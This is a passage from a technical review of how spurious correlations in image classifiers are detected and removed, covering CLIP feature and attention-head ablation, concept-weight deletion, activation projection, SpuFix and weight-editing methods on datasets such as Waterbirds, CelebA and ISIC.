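Researchers can also vary the strength of the planted correlation. *Hide and Seek* (2026) describes an experiment that added an artificial shortcut to a set of photographs at eleven rates, from 0 to 100 per cent. At 0 per cent, the classifier performed equally well with and without the shortcut, and the gap in performance widened as the rate rose. This gap measures how much the classifier relies on the shortcut, so it can be used to check the results of explanation methods. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) also used planted shortcuts. A small classifier still relied mostly on the object when the correlation with background or colour was weak, but the shortcut dominated when the correlation was strong. Further training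 reduced this reliance most easily when the shortcut was separable from the object.

CelebA, like Waterbirds, comes up often. It is the collection of celebrity photographs that Sagawa and colleagues used, with labels for attributes such as gender and hair colour. Its main correlation is that far more of the women than the men are blond. Nobody planted this correlation, but the labels let researchers pick out the exceptions.

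UrbanCars has two planted correlations. The task is to tell city cars from country cars, and both the background and an object beside the car predict the answer. In the original experiments on the dataset, suppressing one shortcut could make a model rely more on the other.

### Ablating sparse autoencoder features in CLIP

Several editing experiments use CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP has one network that turns a picture into a list of numbers and another that turns text into a list of the same length. Training brings each picture's list close to its caption's. To classify a picture, researchers compare its list with those of sentences such as "A photo of a waterbird" and pick the closest sentence. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no training on the task.

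CLIP used in this way never trains on Waterbirds, so any link it makes between waterbirds and water must come from the captioned images it was trained on. Waterbirds supplies labelled exceptions to that link.

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the running total at each of the 12 layers of a CLIP image network. Each SAE had 49,152 features for 768 activations. They divided the training pictures into those with the spurious attribute and those without it, and selected feature j if

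average fⱼ (with the attribute) > average fⱼ (without it) + τ

They then set the selected features to zero, one layer at a time. They tried values of the threshold τ between a millionth and 1 on a separate set of pictures and kept two settings. The strict setting had to be best for overall and worst-group accuracy together. The relaxed setting favoured the worst group and allowed accuracy on the other groups to fall by up to 4 percentage points.

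One control applied the same selection rule to the network's own neurons, and the other ablated features at random. The table shows the highest worst-group accuracy at any layer, in per cent.

| Switched off | Waterbirds, strict | Waterbirds, relaxed | CelebA, strict | CelebA, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.4 | 22.4 | 77.8 | 77.8 |
| Selected SAE features | 24.6 | 36.6 | 81.1 | 86.7 |
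| Selected neurons | 22.4 | 22.4 | 78.9 | 80.6 |
| Random SAE features | 22.4 | 22.6 | 77.8 | 78.9 |

On CelebA, the task was to recognise gender, with blond hair as the spurious attribute, which is the reverse of Sagawa and colleagues' task. Overall accuracy did not fall in any of the four SAE results, and it rose by one or two points under the relaxed setting.

The controls support the idea that SAE features separate the spurious attribute better than neurons do, as expected if the attribute is spread over many neurons that also do other things. On Waterbirds, ablating neurons changed nothing, so the search probably found no set of neurons worth removing.

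The strict gains are small, however. The Waterbirds test set contains 642 waterbirds on land, so a rise from 22.4 to 24.6 per cent means 14 more correct answers. The CelebA scores move in steps of 0.56 points, which suggests a group of 180 pictures and six more correct answers. Joseph and colleagues also used test results to pick the best of several SAEs and twelve layers, which inflates the figures. The CelebA result is still hard to attribute to chance, because the best SAE improved on the unedited model at every layer and random ablation under the strict setting never did. On Waterbirds, only five of the twelve layers showed an improvement.

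Even in the relaxed result on Waterbirds, the model misclassifies nearly two thirds of the waterbirds on land, while random guessing would misclassify half. The selection rule may be part of the reason, because as written it picks features that are more active on water than on land. Those features should be mostly inactive in a picture of a gull in a forest, so setting them to zero would change little there.

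The best layers were 2 and 5 for Waterbirds, and 7 to 9 for CelebA. Joseph and colleagues suggest that a diffuse cue like a background is easiest to isolate in early layers, before it mixes with other features, while a local cue like hair colour separates better in later layers.

The same method worked much better on a cue that really was planted. When the word "tiger" is written on a photograph of something else, CLIP often labels it "tiger". Joseph and colleagues made copies of ordinary photographs with misleading words written on them, and looked for features that were more active on the copies. Removing 495 features, or 1 per cent of the dictionary, raised accuracy on three sets of such pictures from 66 to 72 per cent, from 63 to 67, and from 54 to 79. Accuracy on normal ImageNet pictures fell by 0.7 points. Each copy differed from its original only in the added word, so the comparison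 was unlikely to pick out features related to anything else, whereas pictures of birds on water differ from pictures of birds on land in many ways besides the background.

### Removing attention heads from CLIP

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, removed whole attention heads. CLIP's image network is a transformer, so apart from a normalisation step its final list of numbers is a running total:

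image = Σ (contributions of heads) + Σ (contributions of MLPs) + starting value

Each contribution has the same form as the list for a sentence, so text can label it. Gandelsman and colleagues collected 3,498 short descriptions. For each head in the last four layers, their procedure picks the description whose direction captures the most variation in the head's output across pictures, projects that direction out, and repeats. The top descriptions for one head all mentioned letters of the alphabet, and those for another were all places, such as an urban subway station.

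They read these lists, manually marked the heads that specialised in location, and replaced those heads' contributions with their averages. As a control, they did the same to ten random heads, repeated this five times, and reported the best result. *Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) later repeated the experiment on the same three model sizes. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

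| Model | Unedited | Best random heads | Location heads | Unedited (Yeo) | Location heads (Yeo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 45.6% | 52.3% | 57.5% | 49.7% | 62.3% |
| ViT-L | 47.7% | 57.7% | 72.9% | 44.5% | 61.8% |
| ViT-H | 37.2% | 37.0% | 43.3% | 50.3% | 58.7% |

The best-known result here is the gain of 25 points on ViT-L. Removing random heads gained 10 points on the same model, so up to two fifths of the improvement may not depend on knowing what the heads do, although this control is demanding because it uses the best of five random draws. In the repetition, the gain on ViT-L was 17 points, and the unedited ViT-H started 13 points higher than in the original. Both studies found an improvement on every model, but its size evidently depends on details of the set-up.

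Gandelsman and colleagues changed only what each head adds directly to the final sum, so later layers still received the head's real output. Backup heads therefore could not compensate the way they do for name movers in GPT-2, but information about the background could still reach the answer through those later layers.

*Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) extends the approach to other image networks and gives results for all four groups. The table shows four of its six models.

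| Model | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on water | Landbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50.7 → 74.6 | 53.4 → 74.4 | 92.0 → 81.4 | 94.8 → 85.7 |
| DeiT | 73.3 → 81.5 | 78.7 → 88.6 | 98.5 → 97.1 | 99.1 → 98.0 |
| DINO | 80.0 → 91.1 | 83.2 → 94.3 | 98.5 → 94.4 | 98.2 → 95.6 |
| DINOv2 | 96.7 → 98.1 | 97.1 → 97.8 | 99.4 → 98.9 | 100.0 → 99.7 |

The two groups on the left gained in every model, while the two on the right lost about ten points with CLIP and a little with the other models. Some loss is unavoidable there, because the background indicates the correct answer and a model that stops using it loses useful information.

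The edit requires someone to read the descriptions and judge which heads are about location. Yeo and colleagues instead used pictures that break the pattern, and compared the heads that dominated CLIP's decision when it was wrong with those that dominated when it was right. They took the first group to carry the background and the second to carry the bird. This method needs background labels, at least for a validation set, though labels predicted by CLIP worked about as well on the two larger models.

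They mean-ablated the background heads and also strengthened the bird heads. To do this they asked GPT-4o for visual differences between the two kinds of bird, turned the answers into directions u of length 1, and applied

z′ = z + u(u·z)

This is projection with the sign reversed, and it doubles the part of the head's output that lies along u. Worst-group accuracy rose to 73.3 per cent on ViT-B, 74.6 on ViT-L and 71.3 on ViT-H. Each step also helped on its own, but strengthening the relevant feature helped considerably more than ablating the spurious one.

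### Deleting the weight of a named concept

The most literal way to remove a feature is to give every feature a name and a weight of its own. In a concept bottleneck model, the final layer receives only scores for named concepts, and computes for each class

score = Σₖ wₖsₖ + b

where sₖ is the score for concept k. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2023), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how to fit such a layer to a network that somebody has already trained. They project the network's activations onto one direction per concept and train only the weights wₖ. If the model uses dogs to recognise beds, an engineer can set the weight from "dog" to "bed" to zero.

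Their editing experiments used training pictures in which, for example, the beds all came with dogs, and test pictures in which they came with cats. Deleting the weight connecting the dog concept to the bed class helped a little. Deleting it and scaling up the class's other weights to compensate gave nearly half the improvement of fine-tuning on pictures from the new setting. Unlike fine-tuning, deletion doesn't require such pictures, only a person who knows that dogs are irrelevant to beds. The edits helped less in a variant of the model with a second path for information the named concepts miss, presumably because information about dogs can also pass through that path.

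The labels on the weights also have to be correct. Projections onto random directions can classify pictures about as accurately as projections onto real concepts, so high accuracy does not establish that the weight labelled "dog" responds to dogs. An engineer should test that weight on pictures of dogs before deleting anything.

In all these experiments, someone knew which attribute was spurious. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) tries to work without that knowledge. It splits a trained network's activations into concept directions and estimates how each would change if one training step corrected the network's mistakes. Spurious concepts tend to increase when the step corrects a missed example of a class and decrease when it corrects a false alarm, whereas concepts that belong to the class change much more evenly. The method then suppresses the suspected spurious concepts while the network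 runs. It still needs images on which the shortcut causes mistakes, and a dataset has none if the spurious correlation has no exceptions.

### How a cue spreads through the layers

Joseph and colleagues found that the best layer for an edit depended on the cue. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) studied this dependence by asking how long a cue can still be removed from the place where it entered the network.

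They ran a classifier twice, on a picture and on a copy with the cue replaced, such as the same bird on a different background. At one layer of the first run, they took the activations at the positions the cue occupies and swapped in those from the second run. Then they let the remaining layers finish. If z is the score for the class the network originally chose, the share of the cue's effect that the swap removes at layer l is

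W = [z(original) − z(after the swap)] / [z(original) − z(without the cue)]

Suppose the score for "waterbird" is 5 with water behind the bird and 1 without it. If a swap at an early layer lowers the score to 1.8, then W = 3.2/4 = 0.8, meaning the swap removes 80% of the water's effect. If a swap at a late layer lowers it only to 4.6, W is 0.1, because by then the water has affected activations elsewhere, such as at the bird's positions.

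Wang and Lu also measured how much of the difference between the two runs still lay within the cue's area. In 80 to 89 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset and network, this share fell before W did, so the cue spread first and became impossible to remove locally some layers later. They call the point after which W stays low "lock-in". They found a stable lock-in for 86 to 93 per cent of the pictures and cues they tested, at a median depth of 57 to 66 per cent of the way through the network.

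Some lock-in is inevitable in a vision transformer. The network usually reads its answer from one extra token that belongs to no part of the picture, so swapping picture tokens after the last layer can't change the answer. The result is informative because lock-in happens so early.

Lock-in also fits the SAE experiment fairly well. With the relaxed setting and one type of SAE, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was between 28 and 37 per cent for layers 3 to 7 of CLIP and stayed below 25 per cent from layer 8 on. The head edits worked in the last four layers, but this need not contradict lock-in, which concerns only the cue's original location in the picture. Gandelsman and colleagues chose heads by what they represent, regardless of where in the picture it came from, and a cue that has moved from its original location may still be concentrated in a few heads.

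Wang and Lu used their finding to build a correction called Evidence Reset, which leaves the classifier's weights fixed. A small trained module picks a layer before lock-in. A second one uses the rest of the picture to estimate what the activations in the cue's area would be without the cue, then fills the area with that estimate. The table gives averages over a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, and includes last-layer retraining, the standard comparison for methods of this kind.

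| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | UrbanCars, worst group | UrbanCars, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 75.8% | 96.8% | 47.7% | 94.7% |
| Last-layer retraining | 89.8% | 96.1% | 66.2% | 94.1% |
| Removing the cue from the picture | 85.7% | 94.1% | 63.8% | 91.9% |
| Reset at one fixed layer | 91.4% | 96.0% | 73.9% | 94.3% |
| Evidence Reset | 93.8% | 96.3% | 77.3% | 94.6% |
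| Reset at the ideal layer | 94.8% | 96.5% | 79.1% | 94.8% |

These are the strongest results in this group of experiments, but Evidence Reset also needs the most information. It requires a mask that marks the cue in every picture, including new ones. For Waterbirds, the mask comes from the dataset's outline of the bird, so the method is given the bird's location. The modules also train on pairs of pictures with and without the cue, which the original classifier never had.

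Averaged over both datasets, worst-group accuracy was about 62 per cent for the unedited classifiers, 79.7 per cent with a reset at a random layer and 85.6 per cent with the full method. About three quarters of the improvement therefore came from the mask and the trained module, and the remaining quarter came from choosing the layer well.

A mask also doesn't help when the cue and the object occupy the same place. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) maps where shortcuts contribute in several datasets, including CelebA and Waterbirds. Some shortcuts had their own area, while others were entangled with the evidence for the right answer.

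### Why the scores do not compare across studies

Before any edit, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 22.4 per cent in Joseph and colleagues' study, 47.7 per cent for Gandelsman and colleagues' ViT-L, and 75.8 per cent in Wang and Lu's study. The first two studies used zero-shot CLIP models of different sizes, while the third used classifiers fine-tuned on Waterbirds. A final score of 93.8 per cent is therefore no evidence that resetting activations works better than removing heads. It is safe to compare an edited model with the unedited one, or one edit with another, only within the same study.

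Studies can usefully compare pruning with a method that leaves the network unchanged. In *A²*, Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026) cropped each picture around the area that a small vision model attended to most, then passed the crop to a larger model. For zero-shot CLIP with a ViT-L, this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 46.9 to 64.5 per cent. This 17.6-point gain is close to what Yeo and colleagues got by removing location heads from a model of the same size, and cropping does not require knowing what any head represents. However, it helps only with cues that surround the object, so it could not help with hair colour.

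### Encoders that barely show the shortcut

An edit can't remove a shortcut that a model doesn't have. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, planned to use Waterbirds to test whether SAEs isolate spurious features in three image encoders: DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer. Their measure was

(accuracy after ablation − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced data − original accuracy)

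The original accuracy comes from a simple classifier trained on the encoder's activations for the correlated pictures. These classifiers did not seem to learn the correlation, and Dhimoila and colleagues could not say why. As a result, the fraction's denominator, which is the gap between the original accuracy and the accuracy with balanced data, is nearly zero. They dropped the test, because if those accuracies are 95 and 96 per cent, a chance improvement of half a point would count as removing half the shortcut.

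Newer encoders are also vulnerable to spurious correlations. Rammohan and colleagues trained simple classifiers on DINOv2 activations and found a worst-group accuracy of 92.8 per cent for the largest version, with 1.1 billion weights, but only 72.7 per cent for the smallest, with 21 million. The smallest version's average accuracy was 88.7 per cent, and the gap between the two figures shows a clear shortcut. On Spawrious, a dataset with more difficult backgrounds, even the largest version's worst-group accuracy was only 52.4 per cent.

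The training method matters too. Dhimoila and colleagues kept their encoders fixed, whereas Wang and Lu fine-tuned theirs, including a vision transformer of a similar size, and the resulting classifiers clearly relied on a shortcut. Waterbirds therefore remains usable for small or fine-tuned models, but with the largest fixed encoders an edit could show only a small benefit.

### Representing a cue and relying on it

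A large encoder that classifies birds correctly on any background may still represent the background without the classifier using it. For example, it might have one activation for the bird (positive for waterbirds) and one for the background (positive for water), which a final layer adds up with weights w. A waterbird in a forest might give activations h = (1, −3).

| Final layer | Score for h | Answer |
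|---|---|---|
| w = (2, 1) | 2 × 1 + 1 × (−3) = −1 | landbird |
| w = (2, 0) | 2 × 1 + 0 × (−3) = 2 | waterbird |

The activations are the same in both rows, so both models represent the background equally well, but only the first relies on it. For a final layer like this one, reliance on a direction v is w·v. The model represents the cue along v if v·h differs between pictures with and without the cue.

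Gröbner, Arnold and Clement (2026), in *Representation Is Not Reliance*, tested this distinction. They looked for the visual patterns behind a shortcut that one model had learned, then looked for the same patterns in a model trained without the correlation. The second model still represented them as separate, coherent patterns, but they did not predict the class until the researchers restored the correlation in the data. Weakening the patterns also changed how much the predictions relied on them. Finding a water feature would therefore be easy in both models, and only the intervention would show which one had the shortcut.

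The patterns stayed traceable as local features through most of the layers and weakened only at the end, where the network pools information from the whole picture. This is compatible with the other experiment's finding of lock-in at about 60 per cent of the depth, because a cue can remain visible at its original position long after that position has stopped controlling the decision.

Yeo and colleagues found a similar division inside CLIP. The heads that helped most in classifying the background were different from the ones they had ablated to correct the bird classifier. Removing the first set badly damaged CLIP's ability to recognise backgrounds, much more than removing the second set did. They conclude that the second set links the background to the type of bird. Those heads are the better ones to remove, since the model keeps more of its knowledge of backgrounds for other tasks. The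 division did not appear for gender and occupation, where the two sets were identical.

Training can also directly reduce a model's reliance on an unwanted concept. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for any change in the output when the activations change along the concept's direction. In the example above, the simplest version of this penalty would be (w·v)², and training would push the background weight towards zero. They tested the method on a version of Waterbirds in which every training picture follows the pattern. The bird and the background both predict the label perfectly in this data, so nothing in it favours using the bird. With DINOv2 as the encoder, the penalty still brought worst-group accuracy to its ceiling.

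Fel and colleagues also found that erasing a concept can leave some information about it behind. After projection, or a more elaborate method called LEACE, a linear classifier could no longer identify the background from the activations, but a classifier that used their squares and products sometimes could. Suppose an activation is always 0 for land and either 1 or −1, equally often, for water. Its average is 0 in both cases, so a linear classifier can't separate them, but its square separates them perfectly. Later layers are not linear, so they could learn to use the remaining information.

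## Case studies of spurious correlations found in real image data

Unlike the shortcut deliberately built into Waterbirds, shortcuts in ordinary photographs have to be discovered. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of photographs. Heatmaps from LRP, the method that Yeom and colleagues later used for pruning, showed that the classifier recognised many horses by a line of text naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried this tag. When the researchers removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the picture "horse".

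Test pictures from the same collection carry the same tags, so relying on the tags raises the classifier's usual accuracy score. The classifier was an older type of model than a neural network, but neural networks learn similar cues.

### Sorting heatmaps to find suspects

Nobody can read a heatmap for each of the million or so training pictures in ImageNet. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts heatmaps into groups, and Anders and colleagues extended it to large datasets. For each class, their version does the following:

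1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every picture.
2. Link each heatmap to the most similar ones and split the result into clusters.
3. Score the class by how far apart the clusters are, relative to the spread within them.

A person then inspects the most distinct clusters in the highest-scoring classes. In ImageNet, this inspection found a watermark on garbage trucks, Chinese characters printed across pictures of cartons, and the heads of shop mannequins wearing stoles. For swimming trunks, one cluster contained bare male torsos, but it was only the third most distinct of 32. The top two showed good examples of swimming trunks, so the method still needs human judgement.

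Anders and colleagues checked the score by hand on 103 classes. Among the 20 highest-scoring classes, it predicted well which ones contained a suspicious pattern. Among the 20 lowest-scoring classes and 63 random ones, it did little better than chance, and a low score did not guarantee that a class was free of shortcuts.

Another of their experiments shows why natural shortcuts are hard to detect. They put a small grey patch on a quarter of the airplanes in one dataset. In a second version, they put the patch on pictures of other things and relabelled those as airplanes, as an attacker might. A standard method that looks for unusual activations found the relabelled pictures perfectly, but it found the patched airplanes no better than chance. Patched airplanes are harder to detect because they still look like other airplanes, unlike a frog labelled "airplane".

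### Cues that trigger the answer on their own

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for what they call harmful spurious features, which can make a classifier predict a class when the object is missing. For example, several classifiers label a hummingbird feeder "hummingbird" even when the only animals on it are bees.

Their method starts from the final layer, where the score for a class is a sum of contributions from the neurons below. They collected these contributions for all the training pictures of a class and found the directions along which they varied most. This rewrites the score for class k as

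score(x) = α₁(x) + α₂(x) + … + constant

where αₗ(x) is the contribution of direction l. For hummingbirds, one direction picked out pictures with a feeder, which was fully visible in 15 per cent of the training pictures.

For each class, a person looked at ten directions. For each direction, they saw five training pictures, heatmaps, and an image optimised from plain grey to increase α. If the optimised image showed a feeder and no bird, for example, the feeder alone was probably enough to trigger the prediction. The review took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, 322 harmful features in 233 classes remained.

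A test of other classifiers used 75 real photographs for each of 100 features, showing the cue without the object. It measured how often a classifier gives a higher score to a real example of the class than to one of these photographs. A value of 1 means always, and 0.5 is chance. All the classifiers trained only on the standard version of ImageNet fell well below 1, so the problem lies mainly in the data. Training first on a larger version of ImageNet, which has separate classes for some of the cues, reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

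Vision transformers allow another kind of search, because they can process a picture with pieces missing. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) remove one of a picture's 196 square patches at a time and record how much the model's confidence in the right class falls. They divide the average fall for patches outside the object's bounding box by the average for patches inside it. A ratio above 1 suggests a shortcut. The method requires annotated bounding boxes and can't detect a shortcut inside them. It may also underestimate the model's reliance on a large background, since removing one patch of water leaves plenty of others. In *Efficient unsupervised shortcut learning detection and mitigation in transformers*, Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues (2025) aim to avoid the need for labels.

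### Projecting an artefact out, or teaching the network to ignore it

Anders and colleagues also offer two ways to correct a shortcut, called Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC). Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) applies the projection formula from the background section and needs no further training. Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC) adds the artefact to images of other classes and fine-tunes the network, so that the artefact no longer predicts any one class.

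A watermark is easy to add by pasting it onto the picture. A mannequin's head looks different each time, so A-ClArC can add it to the activations instead. It uses the same projection formula, but the reference point m is the average activation over pictures with the artefact, so every altered picture receives a typical amount of it. The layers below the altered activations stay fixed during fine-tuning so that the direction v still represents the artefact.

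The test of A-ClArC compared a VGG-16 network fine-tuned with the method on 100 ImageNet classes against a control fine-tuned on unaltered pictures. One artefact was the pattern of cut lines on jigsaw puzzles. When this pattern was pasted over every test picture, the control's accuracy collapsed, while the corrected network classified about half the pictures correctly. The correction also clearly helped with the characters on cartons, but it made almost no difference for the garbage-truck watermark, which had little effect on either network. Accuracy on ordinary pictures did not visibly drop in any of these cases.

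The results for P-ClArC are harder to interpret. In one test, Anders and colleagues added the mannequin direction to the activations of every picture. The average score for the right class fell from 0.91 to 0.48 (out of 1), and projection brought it back to 0.87. But the projection removes the same direction that the test adds, so the score would recover even if that direction had little to do with mannequins. They recognised this and checked with heatmaps, which showed that the network relied less on the mannequins' heads after the correction, provided they applied it at a late enough layer.

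A network that classified faces as male or female used shirt collars as a sign of a man. Few women in the data wore collars, so Anders and colleagues computed the collar direction from pictures of men only. This direction also captured uncovered ears. Projecting out the direction reduced the influence of collars on the network's classification of men, but not reliably on its classification of women, whom the correction was meant to help. Overall accuracy also fell.

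### Skin lesions and the damage to clean pictures

ISIC 2019 is a collection of photographs for training networks to diagnose skin lesions. Some photographs show a colourful band-aid next to the lesion. These band-aids appear only with ordinary moles, the largest class, so a network could learn to treat a band-aid as a sign that a lesion is harmless.

Anders and colleagues trained a VGG-16 network on this data to an accuracy of 82 per cent. When they added the band-aid direction to its activations at a late layer, the average probability it gave to the right diagnosis fell from 0.97 to 0.11, and its probability for "mole" rose from 0.51 to 0.94. Projection restored both probabilities almost exactly. This test is circular in the same way as the one with mannequins, and it used mostly pictures from the training data. Heatmaps for three real photographs with band-aids give more direct, though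 very limited, evidence that the network relied less on the band-aid and more on the mole after projection.

Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) found in *Reactive Model Correction* that the same kind of projection can badly damage a network's performance on images without artefacts. They worked with three artefacts in ISIC 2019: band-aids, skin markers and bright reflections. Their alternative, R-ClArC, first runs the network normally. Depending on the version, it then applies the projection only if a detector finds the artefact, only if the network has predicted a class associated with the artefact, or only if both are true.

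The table gives percentage accuracy for the strictest version. In the lower half, they had added a reflection to every test picture.

| Test pictures | Network | Original | Always project | Project only if both conditions hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | ResNet-18 | 83.3 | 61.0 | 83.0 |
| Clean | VGG-16 | 79.5 | 63.8 | 79.2 |
| Clean | EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3 | 51.5 | 84.4 |
| With reflection | ResNet-18 | 50.1 | 45.1 | 50.3 |
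| With reflection | VGG-16 | 20.1 | 56.8 | 27.4 |
| With reflection | EfficientNet-B0 | 57.9 | 51.7 | 63.0 |

Constant projection lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 16 to 34 points. EfficientNet's F1 score, which here seems to give every diagnosis equal weight, fell from 82.0 to 8.5, and its accuracy fell to 51.5 per cent. A network would get about the same scores by calling every lesion an ordinary mole. If EfficientNet was doing this, it missed every cancer, although the correction was meant to stop it from dismissing them.

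This happens because artefact directions are not perpendicular to the directions of other features. Clean images with pale skin or white patches also had high values along the reflection direction, and these features may matter for the diagnosis. In a separate experiment with images of artificial birds, the damage grew with the number of artefacts that Bareeva and colleagues removed at once. This may help explain why Anders and colleagues, who removed artefacts one at a time, saw so little harm.

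Conditional projection avoids nearly all of this damage, but it fails when the conditions miss an artefact. On VGG-16 with reflections, it recovered only 7 points, compared with 37 for constant projection. Using the predicted class as the only condition worked better on pictures with reflections, with accuracies of 59.5, 47.7 and 65.7 per cent for the three networks, but it lowered EfficientNet's accuracy on clean pictures by almost 7 points. The best choice therefore depends on how common the artefact is where doctors will use the network. Projection can remove useful information even when applied only to the right pictures.

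Some shortcuts that models learn from medical images involve no single visible object that could be removed. Neuhaus and colleagues cite a pneumonia detector that performed poorly at new hospitals because it had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from.

### SpuFix and a feature found from one picture

Neuhaus and colleagues correct a classifier by removing the contributions they identified from the class score. If S is the set of directions that a person marked as spurious for the class, then

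new score = score − Σ_{l in S} max(αₗ, 0)

SpuFix subtracts a spurious direction's contribution from a class score when that contribution is positive. For example, if a picture of an empty feeder scores 9 for "hummingbird" and the feeder direction contributes 5 of that, the new score is 4, and another class can score higher. If the feeder direction contributes −2, the score stays the same. SpuFix requires no retraining and changes only the scores of classes with known shortcuts. Transferring it to another classifier requires finding the direction in that classifier whose contributions correlate most strongly with those of the original direction over the training pictures.

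The table shows how well five classifiers distinguished real examples from pictures with only the cue, and gives their ImageNet accuracy. The researchers found the features using the first classifier.

| Classifier | Before SpuFix | After SpuFix | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.630 | 0.763 | 57.4% | 56.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.819 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
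| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.859 | 81.1% | 81.1% |
| VOLO-D5 | 0.882 | 0.907 | 87.1% | 87.1% |
| EVA-G | 0.919 | 0.925 | 89.8% | 89.8% |

The ResNet-50 gained most, closing about a third of the gap to a perfect 1. That figure probably overstates the method's benefit, because Neuhaus and colleagues chose the test photographs from those with the highest values of α, the quantity that SpuFix removes. The gains on the stronger classifiers were small but consistent, and accuracy hardly changed. Some of the accuracy the ResNet-50 lost had come from the shortcuts. For instance, the puck is often outside the cropped area in pictures labelled "puck".

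SpuFix finds its directions using a class's whole training set, while the method in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) needs only one image. It uses SAEs trained on the residual stream at every layer of a vision transformer. For a given image, it starts from the last-layer features that contribute most to the class score, then traces back, layer by layer, to the features that contribute most to those. Keeping the top three features at each layer gives a circuit small enough to read. For one image of a freight car, a late "freight car" feature depended on earlier features for containers, wheels and graffiti.

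They did this for seven ImageNet classes with known shortcuts and ablated one feature in each, such as graffiti.

| Version | Separation of real examples from cue-only pictures | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original transformer | 0.854 | 84.9% |
| One feature ablated per class | 0.904 | 84.8% |
| SpuFix | 0.917 | 84.8% |

Ablating one feature achieved about four fifths of SpuFix's improvement, which suggests that a feature found in one picture also represents the cue in others. This is some of the clearest evidence that interpretable features can help correct a model on real data. However, the researchers already knew from Neuhaus and colleagues which classes had shortcuts, and they chose pictures that contained the cue. The experiment therefore shows that an SAE can isolate a known shortcut from very little data, which is easier than finding an unknown one.

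### Rewriting a layer's response

An engineer can also change how a network responds to a cue without deleting the cue. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) do this in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*. They treat a layer as a memory that receives a pattern k and returns Wk. Suppose a classifier fails on vehicles in snow. Let k be the pattern the layer receives where there is snow, and v the output it gives for ordinary road. The edit makes the layer respond to snow as if it were road. For one pattern and a purely linear layer, the new weights are

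W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

where C is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary pictures. Multiplying by k gives W′k = v, as intended. For any other pattern q, the output changes by (v − Wk) times qᵀC⁻¹k / kᵀC⁻¹k. That fraction is 1 for snow and close to 0 for patterns unrelated to it, so the edit leaves most of the layer's behaviour alone. Patterns that overlap with snow, such as white paint, will change somewhat.

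The method needs a picture with the cue marked and a copy with the cue replaced. One such pair can be enough. In one test, a sheet of paper with the word "iPod" on it made CLIP label various household objects as iPods. An edit based on a single picture of a teapot, with the word replaced by blank paper, corrected the other objects too. Fine-tuning on the same picture worked less well because the model began to label other things as teapots. Training on a teapot without the misleading word can teach the model to ignore the word, but it can also teach the model to predict "teapot" more often, and fine-tuning does not separate the two effects.

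### Editing one weight

Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, change just one weight per class. They copy the classifier and retrain the copy's final layer to recognise the spurious attribute, such as gender. They then score each weight in that layer by its activations and gradients, with a preference for weights specific to the attribute. In the original classifier, they replace the corresponding weight w with

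w′ = r · [−(‖w‖² − w² + 1)/w] + (1 − r) · w

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squares of all the weights leading to that class, and r, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the edit. At r = 1, the boundary for the class is perpendicular to its old position.

This edit changes only one weight, but the change can be large. If w is 0.05 and ‖w‖² is 1, the expression in square brackets is about −40. Even with r = 0.02, the new weight is about −0.75. A neuron that counted slightly in favour of the class now counts heavily against it, so the edit counteracts the shortcut instead of deleting it.

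The table compares worst-group accuracy with that of last-layer retraining. In MetaShift, cats are photographed mostly on sofas and beds, and dogs with benches and bikes. The test images show both animals with shelves.

| Dataset | Unedited | One weight per class | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 75.3% | 93.2% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 48.8% | 84.9% | 88.3% |
| MetaShift | 62.1% | 78.3% | 72.8% |

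These are large gains for such a small edit. Hakemi and colleagues describe the method as needing no group labels, but they choose r by checking when the worst group improves and when another group becomes the worst, which requires those labels. The best r also differed widely between datasets, so someone who didn't know which group was failing would have no way to set it.

### Cues that people cannot see

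All these corrections require a person to recognise first that a cue is irrelevant. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied cues that no person would notice. Cameras and image software leave faint traces in an image's pixels, and these traces depend on settings such as focal length, exposure time and JPEG compression strength. The settings correlate with what a picture shows. In Re-LAION-2B, a large collection of captioned pictures, football photographs tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

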